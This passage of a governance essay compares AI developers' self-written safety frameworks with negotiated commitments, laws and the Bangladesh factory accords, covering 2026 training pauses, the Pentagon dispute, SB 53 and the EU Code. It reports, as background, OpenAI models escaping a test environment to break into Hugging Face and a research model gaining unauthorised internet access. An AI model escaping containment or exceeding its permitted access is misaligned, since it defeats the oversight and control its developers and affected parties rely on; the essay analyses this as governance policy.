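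The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compared developers more systematically in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which used seven reviewers and 37 indicators. The institute found that four developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause. It is not neutral on this subject, having organised a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its opinions may well influence the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement, but they matter less for a claim about what companies wrote, since anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones. The changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least, fit the finding.

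### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models in August and September 2026, and Anthropic did the same in November. We would not expect this if developers simply did whatever was convenient.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Early in August, OpenAI evaluated Astra, a different, unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused some of the work. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many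 research projects involving Astra or cyber capabilities would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. The company stopped work on Astra before it was sure the model had reached that threshold, which it confirmed only on 1 September. OpenAI wrote this rule alone and could have changed it alone, yet the rule seems to have worked as intended, which makes this case the best evidence in the record for granted rules.

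The rule explains only part of what OpenAI did, since the pause in reinforcement learning also covered other models. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" for that purpose. The July escape had also shown that the existing monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it was not running the monitoring on that model.

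OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but none for an escape, so it is hard to see which clause would have required the pause. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", so it had paused before it finished writing the rule.

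In August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. It told reporters that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced several delays of its own.

News reports conflated separate delays at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the six weeks apply to the initial training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Amodei described two other steps separately. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse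 classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and it had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

| Pause | What stopped | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from early August | Some work on Astra | Yes, if Astra met the Critical threshold, which OpenAI confirmed later |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Only in part |
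| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Probably not |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Probably not |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next model | No |

Anthropic's policy promises to delay a highly capable model when the company has a clear lead. That promise could hardly have applied, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also commits the company to maintaining its existing classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Someone could argue that this commitment made it hold back models the classifiers were not ready for, but Amodei did not rely on it. He called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy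 does not cover, which leaves the decision with the company.

In April Mowshowitz promised to admit that his pessimism was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". Whether a six-week delay qualifies is debatable. Amodei calls it substantial, because American developers are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's share price closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public.

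That is only weak evidence against Hermle and Leicht's claim that investors will not tolerate safety measures that cut into their returns, because a share price moves for many reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in cryptography had been circulating that weekend. Investors may also have expected the delay to be short.

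Outside pressure is another possible explanation. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI developer. Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no particular incident had prompted it. Louis XVIII had recommended giving people what they reasonably wanted while appearing to act on one's own initiative. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic's leadership acted from conviction, prudence or both.

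Pausing also served the developers' own interests at the time. A model that breaks out of its test environment can damage the company that built it, expose it to lawsuits and invite regulation. In the worked example of a rule's survival, these pauses would fall in the years when a developer has little to gain from continuing. They are weak evidence of what the same companies would do if a pause protected other people but meant losing their lead.

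Anthropic's proposals suggest that it still expects to do less alone than under a law. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. That closely resembles the promise his company dropped in February, except that it would bind everyone. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself is trying out a 14-day wait.

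### The limits on military use

Anthropic has refused to give up another of its rules under far more direct pressure. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

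Anthropic did not. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued the government, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted it a preliminary injunction.

A company that kept only convenient rules would probably have given way. Mowshowitz criticizes the scaling policy but credits Anthropic with standing up for what it believed in. He concludes that a developer taking a stand now offers more hope than its promise to take one later. That distinction also fits the 2026 pauses. In each case the leadership was deciding about a danger or demand it already faced, whereas the old pause commitment concerned models that did not yet exist.

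In one week, Anthropic's leadership repealed the pause commitment and risked a large part of the company's business to keep the military limits. It had written both rules and could have changed either, so authorship cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the pause commitment might have required Anthropic to stop building models while its competitors went on, whereas the military limits required it to turn down one customer and did not slow its development of models.

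The government also wanted the limits removed, so it was not a counterparty with an interest in keeping the rule. The case therefore shows that a developer can defend its own rule against a powerful outsider, but it offers little evidence about whether the rule would survive if the developer's leadership came to want it removed.

### The missing agreed rules

To test whether it matters who writes the rules, we would need a developer that had promised another party to pause in the same circumstances that Anthropic's first policy described, and that could not change the promise without that party's consent. No leading developer seems to have made such an agreement. We can count how often companies weakened the rules they wrote alone, but we have no comparable negotiated rules to compare them with. A negotiated pause rule might have failed just as quickly in the competition of 2026, or the parties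 might have made it too mild to matter.

A count would also be unfair to the companies that publish most. Anthropic keeps dated versions of its safety policy, marks what changed between them, and reported its own lapses in the first year. A developer with a vaguer policy and no change log would look steadier, even if its practices had worsened more.

The closest thing to an agreed rule is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to veto some of Anthropic's Risk Reports and the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic has kept both vetoes so far, but they are less than a year old, and nobody has reported the trustees using either. Both also depend on the policy itself, which the board can amend without the Trust's consent.

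## What government signatures and laws have added

A government could be the counterparty that AI safety frameworks have lacked. Since 2023, developers have made joint promises twice to the White House and once to the British and South Korean governments, and OpenAI has made separate commitments to two American attorneys general. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws. On the five-level scale, these cases range from signed promises that nobody can enforce to laws that let a regulator fine a company or take its model off the market.

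### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws, to share information about dangers, to protect model weights, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The administration negotiated the text with the companies. Any of them could have refused to sign, and those that signed faced no penalty for doing nothing.

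Much of the wording was loose, but the White House closed one gap. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind its rivals could have kept releasing new models that weren't covered. In September the administration changed this to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

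The average company met 52 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met 25 of the 30, Google met 24, and Meta and Amazon each met 20. Nvidia met half and Apple met four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, where the average was 92 per cent, though many earned those points because they made no models that generate sound or images.

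A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to explain how. The study also did not compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so a high score does not show that signing made a difference. The early signatories scored much higher than the later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the commitments fitted the early signatories' business better.

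The scores on individual indicators show that all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government that met the researchers' standard. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies kept the promises that suited them, although some of the promises they neglected were also the vaguest.

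### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured more demanding promises from AI companies. Each company that signed agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Signing was voluntary, and the companies that signed chose their own thresholds.

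By METR's count, twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework by December 2025 and six had not. METR's lists omit the other two, IBM and Samsung. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, and it took six months to produce the final version it had promised within three.

Four of the frameworks also give no conditions for halting development, although the companies that wrote them had promised in Seoul to halt it under some conditions.

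Google DeepMind and Anthropic later loosened the pause commitments in their own frameworks, but they could not edit the Seoul text. Anthropic now promises to delay a model mainly when it has a clear lead, which is hard to reconcile with a Seoul clause that makes no exception for competition. That clause still stands, but neither government can do much more than complain if a company ignores it. A company may therefore abandon a signed promise by ignoring it, when it would have rewritten an unsigned one.

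### A president's accord and a king's principles

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

The accord was drafted by the head of one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped to shape (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The heads of the other companies could decline to sign. Microsoft's Satya Nadella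 and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
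3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of this specifies which risks are too high or when a company should stop. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The administration also announced no way to enforce the pact. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

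The accord originally had no timetable. In December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, when they also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

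The public can at least read the accord. The administration had agreed another voluntary framework with the leading developers in August, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it did not publish the text. Without the text, outsiders cannot hold the developers to what they agreed.

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on 4 December he hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten Dumfries House Principles, which newspapers called the "Machina Carta". The King did not grant or give up anything. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, drafted the text after confidential talks with developers, who could object to anything in it. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

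The companies may not have signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that participants from these companies contributed. The foundation did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says the principles are not legally binding, but suggests that critics could later quote them against the companies.

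### What an unenforced signature can do

Sceptics argue that signing a commitment changes little if nobody can enforce it. The Seoul commitments are the best test of this view because they had a deadline and anyone could check whether the signatories met it.

The Seoul signature probably led several companies to write a framework, or at least to write one sooner. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks, or a draft in xAI's case, in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Companies that would have published anyway had no obvious reason to do it in the same ten days. The signature could explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs well before Seoul and Google DeepMind had published one a few days before it.

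It had less effect on the contents, as the missing conditions for halting development show. A journalist can quickly check whether a company has published a document, but judging whether its thresholds are sensible takes an expert, and a company that chooses lenient ones attracts little attention.

On that evidence, most of the six companies will probably hire an auditor by 31 December or soon after, since failing to would be embarrassing and easy to report. It is less clear whether the auditors will see anything important, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common standard for the audit.

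### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI had more to lose when it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business to raise money from investors on more ordinary terms. Attorneys general supervise charities, and either one could have sued to stop the change. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI gave up a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business.

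OpenAI settled the remaining terms in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement listing her conditions for not objecting. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the directors of the business. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

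The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board. He is not a member of the business's board, but may attend its meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

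If OpenAI broke these terms, either attorney general could ask a court to intervene. Members of the public generally could not, because the law leaves the supervision of charities mostly to the state. OpenAI also cannot lawfully rewrite the memorandum on its own. The undertakings therefore reach the fourth level of counterparty power as well as the fifth, which no safety framework has reached.

In September 2024, OpenAI's board had already given the committee the authority to delay releases, which the board could have revoked. A granted rule then became an agreed one with much the same content, so this case is close to the comparison needed to tell whether authorship matters. Negotiation does not seem to have weakened the rule. But it existed for about thirteen months as a grant and has been an agreement for about as long, so we cannot yet say which form lasts longer.

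The undertakings also protect a committee rather than a particular safety rule. They set no capability thresholds, and they left OpenAI's leadership free to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as it began to do in August 2026. If the committee never used its power, OpenAI could steadily weaken the framework without breaking the agreement.

OpenAI accepted the terms because it needed the attorneys general's permission to reorganise. Similarly, William III accepted limits after 1688 because Parliament controlled the taxes he needed for his war. But William had to ask Parliament for new taxes repeatedly, whereas OpenAI needed permission only once. The attorneys general can still sue, but they can no longer bargain by withholding that permission.

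### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties.

The European Commission gave the drafting to thirteen independent experts, who chaired four working groups. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaigners. The developers had their own workshops and commented on three drafts, but none had a veto. On the five-level scale, the companies, which usually consult others, were themselves consulted.

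Companies could still refuse to sign the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still show in another way that it meets the same legal duties under the Act, so refusing is much less useful than Microsoft's refusal to sign the White House accord was.

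A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must set its own criteria for acceptable systemic risks, and may keep developing or selling a model only if its risks meet them. It must review the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act rather than the Code, but a company that signs the Code and then ignores it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies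 with the Act.

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its duty under the Code to proceed only if risks were acceptable did not change. This is the clearest case so far of an agreed rule surviving the withdrawal of a similar granted one. But the agreed rule is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk. It could relax them and still comply, unless the Commission objected that they no longer met the Act's requirements.

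### California and New York

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

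The state does not choose the thresholds or tell a company when to stop. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and nobody else can sue over a breach of the framework.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rework it to follow California's law more closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

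### Breaking a framework, and amending it first

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for a month before release, and a competitor is about to launch a better model. The developer could skip the tests and release its model early.

In California, the attorney general would first have to learn that a developer may have broken its own framework. An employee might report it, or the developer might reveal it in the report it must publish with each new model. The attorney general would then decide whether to sue, and a court, not the developer, would have the final say on what the framework means and whether the developer had broken it.

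It can be hard to settle what a developer's safety framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards in case such a model pursued aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods.

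Even a developer that lost in court might not regret its decision. In an invented example, the early release is worth $50 million and the chance of a penalty is one half. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the developer expects to pay $500,000, or 1 per cent of its gain. Under the European Act's maximum fine, a developer with worldwide revenues of $20 billion would expect to pay $300 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but the European fine could plausibly change the decision, which the Californian fine mostly could not do. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might cost the developer more than the fine.

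The developer could also delete the promise before the release. California would then require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the old text might stay on the company's website for a few weeks after the company had stopped following it. The attorney general would have nothing to enforce, because the developer would be following its current framework. In Europe, a signatory would have to send the amended framework to the AI Office within days, and the Commission could object that it no longer met the Act's requirements, a power that SB 53 does not give California's attorney general.

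A third way around the Californian law is to keep a promise out of the legally binding document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is likewise separate from the framework it wrote for regulators. This separation is prudent, since companies would soon stop publishing their ambitions if all of them became legally binding. But it means California could probably never have enforced the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

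Private plaintiffs have to sue under a law other than SB 53. Duball describes a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face in which the plaintiffs sue OpenAI under California's computer fraud statute. They cite SB 53 only to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its models acted autonomously.

### When a broken promise is a deception

Consumer-protection law applies even to promises a company made on its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. States have similar laws. SB 53 also specifically bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

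The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies, which are also rules that a company writes and can change alone. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC charged that the rewriting was unlawful too, and the company settled in 2004.

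That case suggests that an amendment does not always release a company from its earlier promises. But Gateway's customers had given the company their information under the old policy, and could point to what they had lost. People who used Claude in 2025 because Anthropic had promised to pause would find it much harder to show a loss. The FTC would also have to show that such a promise mattered to ordinary customers. It probably mattered more to researchers deciding where to work, and consumer law does little to protect them.

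A company's promise about the future is deceptive only if it misled people when the company made it, for example because the company never meant to keep it. A later change of mind does not make it deceptive. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, and it announced the revision. It would be easier to bring a case against a company that stopped following its framework while still claiming to follow it. Deception law and SB 53 therefore both encourage developers to amend their frameworks openly rather than neglect them.

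A company that settles with the FTC usually accepts a consent order, often for twenty years, that it cannot change alone. A rule that a company granted on its own and then broke can thus become an agreed rule that the FTC enforces, though the company may still violate it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. The FTC later charged it with violating the order, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The order did not prevent the alleged violations, but it made them far more expensive than they would have been under the original privacy policy.

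### Whether negotiation waters rules down

Compared with the lawmakers' first drafts, nearly all of these rules became milder. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, lost a requirement for independent audits shortly before it passed. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban and fines of up to $30 million, but the agreement with the governor removed both.

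The European drafts show something similar. The first draft of the Code named six systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The final version requires signatories to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research are no longer on the compulsory list. Companies had lobbied for a lighter text, but the experts also had to stay within what the Act allowed, so we cannot attribute every cut to lobbying.

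Another comparison is with what the developers had already promised on their own. The table shows whether each text can make a developer stop and what outside check it provides.

| Text | Duty to stop | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Outsiders attack models to find flaws |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, above thresholds the company chooses | The company explains how it involves outsiders |
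| EU Code, 2025 | Yes, if risks are unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office |
| SB 53, 2025 | Only if the company's framework contains one | The company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| OpenAI's undertakings, 2025 | A committee may halt a release | Two attorneys general |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | An auditor the company hires |

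The accord requires less than several of its signatories had already promised. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing safety, and Anthropic's policy provided for outside reviews. Both companies' frameworks also set capability thresholds, which the accord does not. Because the text also had to be acceptable to Meta, Nvidia and xAI, it was unlikely to match the strictest signatory's framework.

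The Seoul commitments, by contrast, were stricter than the rules most of their signatories had set for themselves. In May 2024, few of these companies had any safety framework, and hardly any had publicly promised to stop developing a model if certain conditions were met. The commitments were looser than Anthropic's policy at the time, but signing them did not require Anthropic to loosen that policy.

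Negotiation therefore seems to pull rules towards the middle, requiring more of the laggards and little or nothing new of the leaders. This does no harm as long as the leaders keep their own stricter rules, but a common standard gives them a respectable fallback. No signed text required Google DeepMind or Anthropic to keep the safeguards they turned into industry recommendations.

Voluntary practice is turning into law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law on frontier AI. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House's voluntary commitments among the building blocks already in place. Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions suggests that a federal law modelled on SB 53 could leave much of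 its content to the developers.

Congress might still ask for more than that, and the accord's signatories accepted that turning their promises into law might eventually make sense. But what the developers put in their own frameworks before then will probably influence how much any such law requires. If a company withdraws a rule now, legislators can no longer cite it as proof that the industry can operate under it.

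## What workers, unions and outside inspectors can add

To enforce a developer's framework, a regulator first has to find out what the developer is doing. The developer's staff often know already, and an inspector based on site can ask them. Staff or inspectors could make good counterparties, but AI developers have so far given them little power. The clothing industry has gone further. In 2013 it started two safety programmes in the same country at almost the same time, one run by companies and the other agreed with unions.

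### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey office building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Several clothing factories on its upper floors supplied brands such as Benetton and Primark. Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, recount that workers had raised concerns about the building with their managers, but that the factory owners still sent them in that morning.

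Many Western brands relied on private auditors to check their suppliers, with poor results. An auditor had visited the Tazreen Fashion factory a few weeks before a fire killed at least 117 people there in November 2012. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed, unions and campaigners persuaded brands to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which built on an earlier agreement that only two companies had joined. Seventy-five retailers had backed it by its launch in July 2013, according to CorpWatch's *Rival Safety Agreements for Bangladesh Garment Factories Announced*. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, did not want to be legally bound by it, so they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

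| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions | Brands |
| Signatories | More than 190, mostly European | About 30, mostly American |
| Planned length | Five years | Five years |
| Duties to suppliers | Keep buying from them for two years, at prices that allow for repairs | No rule on prices |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Inspections | More than 2,000 factories | More than 900 inspections |
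| Repairs by late 2018 | Nearly 90 per cent of the hazards from the first inspections | 428 factories had finished all the main repairs |

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the Accord's arbitration clause against two brands, arguing that they had failed to deal with hazards the inspectors had found. Both brands settled, the first in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million for repairs and $300,000 to a union fund. The amount of the first settlement and the names of both brands remain secret.

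These cases worried other companies. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* quotes lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills advising companies considering the next version to note a recent decision that the commitments were binding. Pogust Goodhead (2021), another law firm, adds that unions could hold each signatory individually accountable. A brand that broke the agreement therefore could not expect to go unnoticed among other violators, as a company might under an unenforced joint pledge.

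The Accord also gave workers' representatives the power to enforce it. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which supports the Accord, stresses that these representatives had signed it and had a strong interest in holding brands to it. Hanover's professors had no such ally in 1837. But arbitration was slow. Each of the two cases took more than a year, and the unions brought no others during the five-year agreement.

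The published results do not show which programme made factories safer. The Alliance reported an overall repair rate of 93 per cent, slightly above the Accord's figure. But each programme measured its own work, some factories belonged to both, and both dropped factories that refused to make repairs, which raised the average for the rest. These figures are too crude to show whether the threat of arbitration made brands try harder.

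### Who joined which programme

Comparing the two programmes is a fairer test than comparing the constitutions. The programmes covered the same hazards in the same industry. Both followed the same disaster, so temporary pressure affected them about equally. The remaining problem is that brands chose which one to join.

Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify 1,356 firms that imported clothes from Bangladesh, then checked which had joined the Accord or the Alliance. Their estimates imply that an American firm's odds of signing the Accord were about a seventh of a similar foreign firm's. Nationality made no clear difference to whether a firm joined the Alliance. Firms with a public brand or their own shops were more likely to join either programme. So were firms listed on a stock exchange, whose odds of joining were about 14 times those of unlisted firms for the Alliance,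 but only about three times for the Accord. These figures are rough because they rest on a few dozen signatories.

Some American firms had said publicly that the Accord exposed them to too much legal liability. This may partly reflect how easy it is to sue a company in the United States. It also means that the firms most worried about a court enforcing their promises tended to avoid the programme that allowed this. If Accord brands did behave better, we could not tell how much was due to the agreement and how much to the kind of company willing to sign it.

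Most firms signed neither programme. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to signatories of either one. A little-known firm could benefit from a safer industry without paying for inspections.

### What happened after five years

Neither group of companies withdrew its programme early, so the granted rule lasted as well as the agreed one over the planned five years. The two differed more afterwards.

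The unions and brands began negotiating a successor to the Accord well before it expired, and agreed on one in June 2017. Companies had to sign again, and only sixty had done so by January 2018, when a group of investors urged the rest to join. By March 2019, 192 had signed. The Alliance closed at the end of December 2018 and handed its helpline and training to local organisations. Some of its former members helped set up a smaller local body, Nirapon, in March 2019.

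The main threat to the Accord came from outside it. In May 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered it to stop work by November, though the Supreme Court suspended the order. The government argued that its own inspectors were ready to take over, and some factory owners complained that the brands had never paid enough for the repairs. In 2020 a new Bangladeshi council took over the inspections. Its members included factory owners, who had carried out most of the repairs but had not been a party to the Accord, as well as brands and unions.

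Brands and unions nevertheless kept a binding agreement. More than 175 companies signed a new International Accord in its first year, and in November 2023 the two sides negotiated another agreement for Bangladesh, as the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records. The binding agreement has outlasted the company-run Alliance by years. One likely reason is that the unions had the organisation, money and motive to seek renewal each time, whereas the Alliance's members only had to let their programme end.

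### Google's weapons pledge

Google's staff won a safety rule in 2018 but gained no right to stop the company from dropping it. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI Principles that listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

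Google's leadership wrote the principles and could change them without asking the employees whose protest had prompted them. In February 2025 the company removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In April 2026 a Google spokeswoman said that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which allows much that the 2018 text ruled out.

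The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, much longer than Anthropic's promise to pause. The memory of the protest may have protected it for a while. Or keeping it may have required little sacrifice from Google until governments began to spend heavily on military AI, in which case the pledge failed about when the theory of credible commitment would predict.

### What researchers can win without a vote

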